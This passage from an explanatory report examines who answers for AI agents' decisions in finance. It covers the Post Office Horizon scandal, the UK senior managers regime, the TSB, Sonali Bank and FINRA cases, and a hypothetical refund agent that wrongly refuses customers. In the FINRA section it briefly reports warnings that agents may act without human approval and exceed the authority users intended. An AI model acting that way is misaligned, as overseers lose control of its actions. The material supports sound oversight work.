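In one British case, thousands of people paid for the errors of Horizon, which is accounting software, not AI. The Post Office began installing it in its branches in 1999, and it calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. The Japanese technology company Fujitsu supplied and maintained it.

Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches under a contract with the Post Office. The traditional contract required them to make good, without delay, any losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office treated it as the sub-postmaster's debt. The software had no button for disputing the figure. To start a new accounting period, sub-postmasters had to put in the missing money or accept that they owed it.

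Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire, called the Post Office's helpline 91 times about shortfalls he couldn't explain. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. In 2007 the High Court ordered him to pay, reasoning that he had signed the accounts and so had to prove them wrong. He represented himself, and the evidence he needed was in computer systems that Fujitsu controlled. The legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

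Others were left with criminal records. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions. Horizon showed a shortfall of more than £36,000 at the village post office Jo Hamilton ran in Hampshire. She pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a charge of theft, and she repaid the money. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, which made it harder for defendants to challenge the figures.

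Alan Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office together. In March 2019 the High Court ruled that the Post Office had misapplied the contract, which required it to show that a shortfall was a real loss before holding a sub-postmaster liable for it. In December the court found that errors in Horizon could cause shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. By then the Post Office had settled for £57.75 million, of which the claimants received about £12 million after their lawyers and funders were paid.

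The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions from the Post Office scandal in April 2021, and a 2024 Act of Parliament cancelled most of the rest. The government has funded the redress, which passed £1 billion in June 2025, and people with overturned convictions can choose a fixed payment of £600,000. The public inquiry's first report, in July 2025, found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. A Fujitsu executive told Parliament in January 2024 that the company had a moral obligation to contribute to the redress.

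As the High Court later read it, the contract clause made sub-postmasters pay only for their own mistakes and those of their assistants, so the clause alone did not cause the harm. The harm came from treating the computer's figure as proof of a mistake when the accused couldn't inspect the system and the organisation demanding the money controlled the records. An AI agent's log of a reviewer's approvals could be misused in the same way.

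The bank's reviewer is better protected than Castleton was, because an employee can challenge a wage deduction or an unfair dismissal, and insurers have agreed not to pursue most employees for losses. A firm that hires genuinely self-employed people to check its agent's decisions would avoid most of those protections. If their contracts made them pay for errors they missed, these reviewers would be in much the same position as the sub-postmasters.

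## What must a senior manager in UK finance answer for?

The sub-postmasters had to answer for a computer system they could neither inspect nor change. UK financial regulation is meant to put responsibility on people with more power. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) makes named individuals answerable for parts of a financial firm. If the bank in the £600 refund case breaks a rule, the regulators can fine it and also ask who was in charge of refunds and what that person did to prevent the breach.

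The regime grew out of the 2008 banking crisis. In 2013 a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had avoided responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The regime has applied to banks since 2016, to insurers since 2018 and to most other firms that the FCA regulates since 2019. The FCA enforces it with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

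### Whom the regime covers

| Part of the regime | Whom it covers | What it requires | In the £600 refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior managers | People in functions that need the regulators' approval, such as chief executive or head of operations | A written statement of what each person is responsible for | The head of operations |
| Certification | Other staff who could seriously harm the firm or its customers | The firm checks every year that they are fit for the job | Possibly the manager of the disputes team |
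| Conduct rules | Nearly everyone except staff such as cleaners and receptionists | Basic standards of behaviour, with extra rules for senior managers | All of these people, the reviewer and the support worker |

A bank normally needs the regulators' approval before it can put someone in a senior management function. Its application includes a statement of responsibilities, which lists what the person will be in charge of. The bank also keeps a map of how these responsibilities fit together, so that no one can later claim an activity was nobody's responsibility.

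Under the conduct rules, staff must act with due skill, care and diligence, and act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to make sure their part of the business is under effective control and follows the rules. If they delegate a responsibility, they must choose a suitable person and supervise them.

The delegation rule is hard to apply to AI agents because it requires delegating to a suitable person. A head of operations who lets an agent refuse refunds probably can't satisfy the rule by showing that the software was suitable. She would need to show that a suitable person was in charge of the agent and that she supervised that person.

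The conduct rules apply to the reviewer too. Approving refusals without opening the files could be a failure of skill and care. A bank that gives a reviewer a formal written warning for breaking a conduct rule has had to report it to the FCA. Using self-employed reviewers probably wouldn't avoid this, because the law counts people as employees for these rules if they personally provide services under the firm's supervision or control. A self-employed reviewer could therefore have an employee's duties under the regime without protection against unfair dismissal.

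### What the regulator has to prove

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gives every senior manager a "duty of responsibility". To penalise someone under it, the regulator must prove three things:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. At the time, the senior manager was responsible for managing the activity in which the firm broke it.
3. The manager did not take the steps that a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

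The regulator doesn't have to show which person or machine made the mistake. Even if nobody can trace an error through a chain of agents, the head of operations is still responsible for the activity as a whole, because she accepted that responsibility in writing before any agent refused a customer. This deals with part of the responsibility gap, though the third element still depends on how much she could have done.

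A wrong refusal by the agent doesn't automatically put the bank in breach of the FCA's rules, which mostly concern how a firm runs its business. For example, firms must investigate complaints competently and look for recurring problems behind them. Under the Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, they must also avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. One wrong refusal among thousands would rarely break these rules, but 400 of the same kind, continuing while complaints came in, probably would.

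The regulator must show that each of the three elements is more likely true than not. In 2013, Parliament passed an Act that would have required senior managers to prove they had taken reasonable steps once the regulator had shown a breach in their area. The government dropped this requirement before it took effect, and critics accused it of giving in to the banks.

The change matters a great deal for AI, because an agent that nobody could explain would be a serious problem for the head of operations if she had to prove her innocence. Under the current law, any gap in the evidence counts against the regulator. But the regulator doesn't need to explain the agent either, because the case is about what the manager did, and the evidence for that is in minutes, reports and emails.

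In 2009, before the regime began, the Financial Services Authority (the FCA's predecessor) fined the London wealth management arm of the Swiss bank UBS £8 million after employees traded with customers' money without permission. It then tried to fine the unit's chief executive, John Pottage, £100,000. He had reviewed the business when he took over in 2006, dealt with problems as they appeared, and ordered a full overhaul in 2007, but the regulator argued that he should have ordered it months earlier. In 2012 an independent tribunal cancelled the fine because the regulator hadn't proved that his approach was unreasonable.

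### What counts as reasonable steps

The Act doesn't list the steps a senior manager must take. Under its guidance, the FCA considers what a competent senior manager would have done at the time, in the same job and circumstances, and it has said it won't judge with hindsight. It looks at what the manager knew or should have known, whether they set up suitable controls and supervised the people they delegated to, and how quickly they dealt with warning signs.

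The words "should have known" stop a manager from gaining by staying ignorant. If the bank's complaints team has overturned 30 of the agent's refusals for the same reason, the head of operations can't defend herself by saying nobody told her. The regulator would ask why she had no arrangement for hearing about the reversals.

A senior manager who supervised well has a complete defence even if the business breaks the rules, unlike a bank that is vicariously liable for an employee. Pottage's business broke the rules while he was in charge, and he still won his case.

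### TSB's failed migration, 2018

The nearest precedent for an AI case involves an ordinary computer system from an outside supplier. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought the British bank TSB in 2015, TSB still ran on technology from its former owner, Lloyds Banking Group. TSB decided to move its customers to a new platform, which Sabadell's technology company, SABIS, would build and run. SABIS relied on dozens of other suppliers.

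TSB moved its customers' records to a new platform over a weekend in April 2018. The data arrived intact, but the platform began to fail immediately. Customers couldn't use online banking, the mobile app or the phone lines properly, and the problems affected every branch. TSB did not return to normal until December, and it paid customers £32.7 million in redress. In December 2022 the FCA and the PRA fined the bank £48.65 million.

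In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. The fine would have been £116,600 without the usual 30% discount for settling.

The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB managed its supplier, SABIS, properly. It did not accuse him of dishonesty or of writing bad software. TSB had not formally reassessed SABIS's ability and capacity as the project went on, and it had not obtained enough assurance that SABIS was ready to run the platform. Some of the assurance it did obtain consisted of suppliers' statements about work they still expected to do.

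A head of operations who buys an AI agent can easily make the same mistake by relying on the vendor's accuracy figure. That figure comes from the vendor's own tests and is weak evidence of how the agent will treat this bank's customers next year. On the reasoning in Abarca's case, she would need to ask how the vendor produced the figure, check it on the bank's own cases, and check again after the vendor updates the model. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the FCA considers senior managers no less accountable when their firm uses AI, even if another company supplies the system.

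The comparison is limited because TSB's managers had one clear moment to stop and ask whether the supplier was ready, and the failure was obvious within hours. An agent may work well at first and get worse after an update, or wrongly refuse a small group of customers for months. A manager can do everything Abarca failed to do before launch and still miss these problems.

Abarca's fine was about 0.17% of the bank's. He was the only person the regulators fined over the migration, even though TSB's board had approved it and an independent review by the law firm Slaughter and May had criticised the board for not asking enough questions. Abarca had far more authority than a safety driver or a claims reviewer, so he doesn't fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone well, although he was the executive closest to the technology.

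Unlike most of the costs of a reversed decision, a senior manager's fine cannot be passed on to anyone else. The regulators forbid the firm to pay it and forbid insurance that would cover it, though insurance can pay for the manager's lawyers. The regulators can also ban someone from working in finance, which would cost many executives far more than an £81,620 fine.

### Very few cases, and none about AI

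The regulators have penalised only a handful of senior managers since the regime began in 2016. The best known is Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, whom the FCA and the PRA fined a total of £642,430 in 2018 after he tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a colleague. Abarca's case is unusual because it concerns how a manager supervised a system, while Staley's concerned his own behaviour and did not depend on the firm's technology.

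In both cases, the regulators relied on the conduct rules, not the statutory duty of responsibility. This made little difference for Abarca, since the conduct rule also required reasonable steps, but it means the regulators have hardly tested that duty. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal ruled on how much a manager must do to check a supplier.

None of these cases concerns AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) described enforcement over AI as a future risk, likely to come from breaches of existing duties, such as weak governance. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that by autumn 2026 lawyers were warning that the FCA was about to crack down on AI failings it had found at more than 200 firms.

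With so few cases, a senior manager who wants to know how much checking of an AI agent is enough has almost nothing to go on except a fine over a bank migration eight years ago. The small number of cases doesn't prove that the regime is weak. The regime may make managers more careful, and regulators can privately press a firm to move someone or withdraw an application for approval, though these effects are hard to measure.

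### Which manager answers for the agent?

The regulators have rejected a separate senior management function for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that in many firms attention will therefore fall on the head of operations, who usually runs the technology, and on the chief risk officer. But its lawyers think that every senior manager may have to answer for AI tools in their own area, and that none could avoid this by saying the head of technology is responsible.

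In the bank example, the head of operations might be responsible for payment disputes, another executive for complaints and the chief risk officer for the limits on what the agent may decide. If the agent wrongly refuses 400 customers, the regulator could investigate all three. The complaints executive knows about the reversals, the head of operations can change the agent, and the chief risk officer decides how many errors the bank will tolerate. Shared responsibility gives each a reason to check, but it also lets each assume that another is doing it.

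Addleshaw Goddard describes a harder case. A senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot. Advisers warn her that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly because of limits in the technology that nobody can yet overcome, so she adds imperfect safeguards. The average decision time falls from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the customer gets the same result as before, only faster. In the other 5% the tool fails badly and customers suffer serious harm.

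The lawyers see strong arguments that the manager isn't personally to blame, because the FCA's guidance on its conduct rules stresses personal culpability. But they think the current rules don't settle the question.

A lot depends on what happened after the launch, which the example doesn't cover. A manager who expected such errors could have arranged to find affected customers, for example through regular random checks. If she did, and the bank paid them quickly, approving an imperfect tool looks reasonable. If she accepted the warning and then waited for complaints, the warning becomes evidence against her, because it shows that the harm was foreseeable.

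Staff presumably also made mistakes before the firm adopted the tool, but the example doesn't include their error rate. A manager who can show that the old process failed 7% of customers has a better defence than one who never measured its error rate.

Some AI tools are so opaque that a manager can't examine them in any detail, even with expert help. Addleshaw Goddard sees this as a problem for the manager, because no amount of training would let her understand the tool. A regulator could reply that she can still measure the tool's results, and that if she can't, she shouldn't let it make decisions about customers.

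### The Treasury Committee and "on the hook"

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the financial regulators, examined these problems in a report published on 20 January 2026. The FCA had told the committee that individuals in financial firms were "on the hook" for harm that AI caused to consumers. BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* reports that the FCA had also said it would rely on existing rules, including the SM&CR, and not write new ones for AI.

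Under the law, a senior manager answers only for harm from a breach in her area that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. "On the hook" suggests that she answers for all harm there. Which of the two the regulator means matters a lot to a manager deciding whether to approve an agent.

The committee heard that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque AI tools, and that fear of personal liability might be discouraging firms from using AI. It concluded that the regulators weren't doing enough to manage the risks. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need. A week later, Davidson (2026), in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, reported that lawyers were making similar demands.

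TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI* reports that members of the industry body asked for clarity on how the regime applies to particular uses of AI, especially where unregulated technology companies are involved. Some wanted the FCA to publish non-binding worked examples, while others wanted it to add something only where there was evidence of a clearly defined problem.

This caution is understandable, because detailed guidance can turn into a checklist that firms satisfy only on paper. Vague standards can also help managers. The regulator must prove that a manager acted unreasonably, and an unclear standard makes a borderline case harder for the regulator to win, as Pottage's showed. But most managers would rather know in advance what to do than win in a tribunal years later.

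### The Mills Review on disappearing human control

Mills considered the regime in his review of AI in retail finance, published on 6 July 2026. None of the firms that responded to him argued for changing its model of accountability. He agreed with most of them that it works well while AI assists people or makes recommendations and a human decides.

He thought that when AI prepares an action and a human only approves it, accountability remains clear but oversight becomes harder. He saw the greatest difficulty where AI acts continuously within limits and people only monitor the results, because a senior manager will struggle to show that any human had meaningful control. He warned that the regulator may be unable to identify anyone who was actually responsible for the outcomes of AI decisions, and cited philosophical work on this responsibility gap.

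The bank's refund agent is formally at the approval stage because a reviewer must confirm every refusal. But a reviewer who spends 42 seconds on each case has little more control than someone who checks the totals at the end of the month. If the head of operations tells the regulator that a human approved each decision, she will have to explain what that human could have noticed in the time she allowed.

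A senior manager remains accountable under her statement of responsibilities, however little she or her staff can influence each of an AI agent's decisions. If regulators ignored this, then like the worker nearest the machine, she would take the blame for decisions she could not control. The reasonable steps test protects her only if regulators and tribunals consider how much control was possible.

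Mills expected some relief from technology, since future models may be less opaque and better testing tools could help managers show that they took reasonable steps. He also recommended that the FCA clarify what it expects of senior managers. Firms should be able to show how they:

- monitor the system's behaviour
- keep testing it after launch
- detect when it goes outside its expected limits
- respond to the problems they find

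A manager does most of these things after approving an agent, while much of the older guidance on new computer systems concerns approval and launch. Reversals provide information for all four with little extra work, because a customer, a complaints handler or an ombudsman has already found the error.

He also argued for keeping personal accountability as AI spreads, because a firm racing to adopt AI could treat regulatory fines as a cost of doing business, which is harder for an individual who might lose her career. This argument is plausible, but it depends on managers believing that the regulators will act, and the record gives them limited reason to.

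### The FCA's examples of good practice

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October and changed on 1 December, collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from the regulator's supervision of firms, its discussions with industry and its own AI testing programmes. The examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins expects the FCA to examine financial firms' use of AI more closely, and advises them to compare each of their uses with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

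The FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, according to a media alert reproduced in *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026). Unclear accountability is surprising in firms that must by law keep a map of who is responsible for what. This may be because the map assigns responsibility by business area, such as lending or payments, while an AI system often works across several.

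David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). He argues that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability.

Examples of good practice are a limited guide to personal liability. They show managers what pleases the regulator, but the legal test is what a competent manager could reasonably be expected to do. A manager could fall short of good practice without being unreasonable, or copy every example and still be at fault if her agent fails in a way that none of them covers. A useful standard for the head of operations would address, for example, how many refusals to recheck each month or how many similar reversals should make her stop the agent.

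The FCA can't sensibly give one number for all firms. Rechecking 400 refusals a month might be right for a large bank but impossible for a small lender. Examples can also change quickly, and the FCA revised these after six weeks.

On 24 November the FCA also published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), it reminded firms that their regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. This confirms who must answer for an agent, which was already fairly clear, but it is less clear how much a senior manager has to do.

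### The reforms of 2026

While the FCA was being asked to say more about AI, the government was trying to make the regime lighter. The first changes, which Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) calls tweaks, took effect on 24 April and 10 July 2026. Under one of them, an employee with two overlapping certified roles no longer needs a separate certificate for each.

The Financial Services and Markets Bill, which the government introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May, goes further. It would:

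- take the certification part of the regime out of the Act, leaving the regulators to decide whether to keep some version of it in their own rules
- remove the legal requirement for statements of responsibilities, which the regulators could again require by rule
- let firms fill some senior roles by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval
- remove the legal duties to train staff in the conduct rules and to report breaches

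In July the bill was at the committee stage in the House of Lords. Simmons & Simmons thought it could become law by the end of the year but warned that politics might delay it. The regulators were due to consult on their replacement rules in late 2026, and the industry hopes to cut the regime's administrative work by at least half.

The duty of responsibility isn't among the main changes that Simmons & Simmons lists, so the regulator would still have to prove the same three elements. The simplest proof of the second element is a signed statement of responsibilities. If the new rules made these statements shorter or less frequent, the regulator might find it harder to show whose area an agent was in when it worked across several departments.

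Dropping the reports of conduct breaches could help or hurt junior staff. A reviewer's written warning might no longer reach the FCA, which would help the reviewer's career. But the FCA would lose a sign that a bank was disciplining one reviewer after another for approving the same agent's mistakes, when the cause might be a target that a senior manager had set.

### The bank's head of operations

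The bank's audit found 400 wrong refusals, with redress of £240,000. Suppose, with further invented numbers, that the agent made 50 of these mistakes a month for eight months, and that the customers had all been tricked by callers pretending to be the bank. One in ten complained, and the complaints team or the ombudsman reversed the refusal for each of them, making five reversals a month.

In the case without monitoring, the head of operations receives a monthly report on how many disputes the agent has handled, how fast, and how often reviewers rejected its recommendations. The rejection rate is close to zero, which she takes as a sign that the agent is accurate. The complaints team pays the customers who complain and closes their files, but nobody tells her why it reversed the refusals. The audit finds the pattern after eight months.

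The regulator could prove the first element fairly easily, because the bank kept refusing refunds it owed and failed to look for the common cause behind 40 successful complaints. The second depends on her statement of responsibilities, which covers payment disputes. On the third, she could argue that she bought a tested agent, put a human check on every refusal and saw no warning in her reports. The regulator would answer that the bank had 40 warnings that a competent manager would have asked to see, and that she set a workload that left the reviewers no time to find errors. The reviewers' quick approvals would then be evidence against her.

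She would probably lose this argument. Like Abarca, she relied on other people's assurances without testing them. Her best point would be that another executive was responsible for complaints and should have told her. The regulator might well agree that this executive was also at fault.

With monitoring, the head of operations also receives a monthly list of every reversal and the reason for it. After the first month, she sees five refusals with the same cause and asks experienced staff to recheck a sample of refusals that nobody had challenged. The check takes another month and finds many more. She stops the agent from refusing this kind of claim, tells the vendor, and has the bank refund everyone affected.

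By then the agent has wrongly refused 100 customers, and the redress is £60,000. The bank may still have broken a rule during those two months, so the first two elements could be the same as before. The third is very different because she had a way of learning about errors, used it and acted within weeks, and the dates are on record. A regulator might say that she should have paused the agent after the first month, while the check was running, but a similar argument failed against Pottage.

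Her monitoring kept 300 customers from being wrongly refused and saved the bank £180,000. It probably also protected her from personal sanction, although the agent and its mistakes were identical.

Monitoring only helps if she acts on it. If she had received the list for eight months and done nothing, the regulator could prove she knew about the problem, and her position would be worse than if she had never asked for the list. Some managers might conclude that it is safer not to look. Holding them responsible for what they should have known is meant to prevent this, but it works only if regulators are willing to bring cases against people who didn't look.

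The FCA would be unlikely to impose a formal penalty in either version. TSB's failure affected a large share of its five million customers, and the redress was more than 130 times as large. For 400 customers, the FCA would more probably write to the bank, ask the head of operations to explain, and check that the bank had paid everyone. The duty to explain would still have moved up from the support worker to someone who could change the agent. Most senior managers will probably answer for an agent in this way unless many more customers are affected.

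## What do compliance officers answer for, and how do other countries' finance rules compare?

The head of operations in the invented bank might tell the FCA that a compliance officer had looked at the refund agent before it went live. That could help her show that she took care, but it wouldn't make the 400 refusals the compliance officer's decisions. In most financial firms, compliance staff advise the business and check its work afterwards, and they answer for the quality of both.

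### Three lines of defence

Financial firms usually divide risk control into three "lines of defence". The first line is the staff who serve customers and run the systems, and they have to manage the risks they take. The second line is the compliance and risk teams, who turn the regulator's rules into policies, test whether staff follow those policies, and advise the business. The third line is the internal auditors, who check the work of the first two and report to the board.

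The operator, the reviewer and the head of operations all work on the business side. The compliance officer may have told them which refunds the law requires, and she may recheck some refusals each month. She doesn't approve refusals herself, because she would then be checking her own decisions. She also has no say over the reviewers' daily targets or the agent's budget.

This division is less clear in practice. Few executives would launch an agent against a written objection from compliance, so its advice can work like a veto. Small firms often give one person several of these jobs. Anti-money-laundering law gives one decision to a compliance officer.

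### When an agent closes a money-laundering alert

Banks must check who their customers are and watch for payments that might involve criminal money. Software flags unusual payments, and an analyst closes each alert or passes it on. Brokerage firms have begun exploring AI agents for this work, according to Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a blog post from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms.

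In the UK, an employee who suspects money laundering must tell the firm's money laundering reporting officer, who decides whether to send a suspicious activity report to the National Crime Agency. If an employee's warning gives the officer reasonable grounds for suspicion and she doesn't report it, she can go to prison for up to five years.

Customers don't complain when a bank fails to suspect them, so wrongly closed alerts usually come to light when an auditor, a regulator or a police inquiry reopens the files, months or years later. Someone then asks who allowed the agent to close such alerts, who checked its work and who should have reported the payments.

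Under British rules, senior management must approve a firm's anti-money-laundering policies, though the reporting officer often drafts them. If the firm uses an AI agent, the most important line in the policy sets which cases the agent may close alone. *AML Compliance*, a guide from the screening company sanctions.io, lists this among the questions that become central for the reporting officer, along with how to measure the agent's performance.

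Compliance normally checks a sample of closed alerts. *AML Quality Assurance*, Berkovic's guide for American firms, notes that these checks don't replace the independent testing that the rules also require, and that no regulator publishes an acceptable error rate or a minimum sample size. A small sample can miss mistakes entirely. Suppose an agent closes 10,000 alerts a month, 100 of them wrongly. An officer who rechecks 100 closures at random has a 37% chance of finding no mistakes. Rechecking 300 cuts that chance to about 5%, but at 20 minutes each it takes 100 hours, or nearly three weeks of one person's time.

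The duty to report is the hardest to apply to an agent, because it falls on people who know or suspect something. If the agent closes an alert that no employee ever reads, no employee has a suspicion to pass on, and the reporting officer has probably committed no crime. The regulator can still ask why she let the agent close such alerts unread. Her risk therefore shifts from going to prison over a single case to losing her career over how the whole system was designed and checked.

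When an agent approves a new customer whose passport later turns out to be forged, the business unit that took the customer on must recheck the file and perhaps close the account. The reporting officer decides whether to tell the authorities, and the bank answers to the regulator for the quality of its checks. If the agent instead blocks an honest customer, the support worker may not be able to explain why, because telling someone about a suspicious activity report can be a crime.

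Companies that sell or advise on these systems agree that a human stays accountable, but they differ on which one. Bastiman (2026), writing for the software vendor Napier AI, puts accountability "firmly with the human-in-the-loop", which could mean the analyst who clicks "close". The consultancy Kroll says a human must always own the outcome and refers to the UK rules for senior managers, which place responsibility much higher in the firm.

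### Steven Smith and Sonali Bank

Sonali Bank (UK) had six branches and served the Bangladeshi community in Britain. In February 2011 Steven Smith became its compliance officer and money laundering reporting officer. The regulator had found serious failings in the bank's controls the year before, and nine of the 19 items in its repair plan were still outstanding.

The bank gave Smith too much to do. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2016), he also managed and trained staff, handled data protection, and attended board and audit committee meetings, which could last a full day, to type up the minutes. By August 2013 his department had reviewed 17 trade finance files, when the bank's procedures required 75. He had no time to visit the branches to check on staff.

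Some of the failures had little to do with a lack of time. The bank ran two systems for sending money abroad, and Smith's daily monitoring reports covered only one of them. He assumed they covered both and never checked, so a significant number of payments went unmonitored for more than three years. He let the trade finance team choose which of its own files he would review. In several annual reports he called it "surprising" that staff referred so few suspicions to him, but he didn't investigate why. When the bank later rechecked its files, it submitted 243 more suspicious activity reports.

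Smith kept telling the board that the controls worked. In his annual reports for 2011 and 2012, he said he had enough resources. In 2013 the internal auditors gave the bank's governance their lowest grade, and he described none of their findings as significant in his next report.

The FCA accepted that Smith had lacked support from senior management and had only partial control over his resources. It fined him £17,900 anyway, after a 30% discount for settling early, and banned him from compliance and money-laundering reporting roles. It reasoned that an officer without support still has options, none of which Smith had used adequately. He could have taken his concerns to senior managers and kept a record, gone to the board or the auditors, asked for an independent expert, written the problems into his annual report, or told the FCA in confidence.

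The FCA fined the bank £3,250,600 and barred it from taking deposits from new customers for more than five months, Regulation Tomorrow reported. The chief executive, Mohammad Prodhan, had failed to oversee Smith's department properly or give it enough resources. The FCA first proposed to fine him £76,400, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Sonali Bank (UK) Ltd* (2018), but publicly censured him instead. Smith, who was overworked and needed more staff, paid a fine, but Prodhan did not. However, the findings against Smith covered about twice as long a period, and Prodhan had relied on reports in which Smith said all was well.

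Smith's case predates the SM&CR, which now makes the head of compliance and the reporting officer senior managers, subject to the reasonable steps test. The outcome would probably be similar today.

An officer who oversees an agent could easily end up in Smith's position. If she needs to recheck 300 closures a month and has time for 70, her shortfall is about the same as his was with the trade finance files. Lack of time won't protect her unless she has told the board what she isn't checking. She also needs to know which payments never reach the agent, because a sample of closed alerts can't reveal them. Berkovic describes a similar failure at UBS Financial Services, an American brokerage. A gap in its reporting process led to about two years of missed alerts, and in August 2026 FinCEN, the US Treasury's money-laundering authority, imposed a $125 million penalty.

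### The American rule for compliance chiefs

The United States has no general equivalent of the SM&CR. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each brokerage firm to run a reasonable system of supervision and name its supervisors. The firm's president is responsible for supervision unless they sensibly delegate a task to someone else and have no reason to know that the person is doing it badly.

Under FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 22-10* (2022), the compliance chief's job is advisory, so the title alone doesn't make anyone liable for poor supervision. FINRA will bring a supervision case against a compliance chief only if the firm gave them supervisory duties and they carried those duties out unreasonably. Even then, FINRA considers whether a formal charge is the right response, and whether the firm, its president or a business manager should face the charge instead.

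The case for charging a compliance officer is stronger if the officer ignored several warning signs or probably caused harm to customers. It is weaker if the officer had too few staff, too many competing duties or badly defined responsibilities, or made a genuine effort to fix the problem, such as taking it to the firm's leaders.

From 2018 to 2021, FINRA brought nearly 440 actions over supervision failures and charged compliance chiefs in 28 of them. In 18 of those 28, the compliance chief was also the firm's chief executive or president. The other ten cases, about 2% of the total, were against people whose main job was compliance.

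Smith might have fared better under these factors, since his lack of staff and extra duties would have counted in his favour. But he ignored repeated warnings and didn't tell the board how bad things were. The notice also doesn't cover anti-money-laundering compliance staff.

American regulators can fine individuals for failures in money-laundering controls. In 2020 FinCEN imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, a former chief operational risk officer and chief compliance officer of U.S. Bank. The bank had capped the number of alerts its monitoring software could produce and had too few staff to handle them. LaFontaine ignored warnings from subordinates and regulators, according to Orrick's *Former Bank Executive Assessed $450,000 Penalty* (2020). A bank could do much the same with an agent by letting it close more cases alone whenever the human queue gets too long. The payments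 would go just as unexamined, but the records would show that they had been reviewed.

The cap was a decision about money and staff, which a senior executive had some power to change. Critics of the American system worry more about compliance chiefs who have no such power. The New York City Bar Association's *Framework for Chief Compliance Officer Liability in the Financial Sector* (2021) asks the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, to follow a set of non-binding factors before charging one. It accepts that those who commit fraud deserve punishment. Its main concern is what the SEC calls "wholesale failure" to carry out compliance duties. The SEC should charge this, the framework argues, only if the officer made no good-faith effort and the failure:

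- concerned a central part of the compliance programme
- lasted a long time, or the officer had several chances to fix it
- broke a specific duty on which the SEC had already issued rules or guidance
- came with something that made it worse, such as ignoring an earlier warning from the SEC

Under the framework, a lack of resources would weigh against a charge, and regulators shouldn't use cases against individuals to announce a new rule or interpretation.

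For AI agents, the condition about existing guidance would matter most. Regulators have said little about how many of an agent's decisions a firm must recheck, so a compliance chief who made a reasonable but wrong guess would be safe. Smith might not have avoided liability even under this framework. His failures were central and lasted for years, and both the regulator and the auditors had warned about them. His defence would have rested on good faith and lack of staff.

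### FINRA on AI agents

FINRA's annual report of December 2025 was its first to discuss AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report's section on generative AI, FINRA's *GenAI*, warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users intended, and take so many steps that nobody can trace a result. It suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions, where to keep a human involved and how to limit what the agent can do. It confirms that Rule 3110 still applies when a firm uses generative AI. Ruppert's later post describes the kinds of agent firms are exploring and stresses that the post creates no new requirements.

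The next report, published on 7 December 2026, is more specific. Almazora (2026) reported in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that a quarter of FINRA's member firms had told it they used generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. FINRA suggested keeping agents away from systems that trade, make payments or change accounts, giving them narrow access, logging their activity in detail and making clear who can shut them down. A brokerage that followed this advice couldn't let an agent pay refunds, but it could let one prepare them for an employee.

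A firm might naturally give compliance the power to shut an agent down, because compliance is independent of the business. But Notice 22-10 says a firm can make someone a supervisor by implication, for instance by asking them to review trading in customers' accounts. A compliance chief who approves an agent's output every day and decides when to stop it looks much more like a supervisor than an adviser, so FINRA would have a stronger basis for holding her liable if she used that power badly.

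### Hong Kong, Singapore, Australia and Ireland

Other financial centres also name individuals, but the consequences for those named differ. None of the main regimes below was written for AI, so Singapore's proposed AI guidelines have a separate row.

| Rules | Who is named | Standard | What can happen to the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong: Managers-In-Charge (2017), for brokers and fund managers | At least one manager for each of eight core functions, including compliance, money laundering and IT | Existing law: managers share in the firm's misconduct if they consented to it or it resulted from their neglect | Reprimand, fine, suspension or ban |
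| Singapore: individual accountability guidelines (in effect since 2021) | Senior managers of core functions, including compliance | Firms should hold them responsible for their staff and their part of the business | No penalty under the guidelines themselves, but the regulator considers them when it assesses the firm |
| Singapore: AI risk guidelines (proposed in November 2025) | The board and senior management | Oversee AI risk, list where the firm uses AI and judge how much each use matters | As for the other guidelines |
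| Australia: Financial Accountability Regime (banks from 2024, insurers and pension trustees from 2025) | Directors and senior executives, including the heads of compliance, dispute resolution and customer remediation | Honesty, care, and reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches | Loss of deferred pay, or disqualification |
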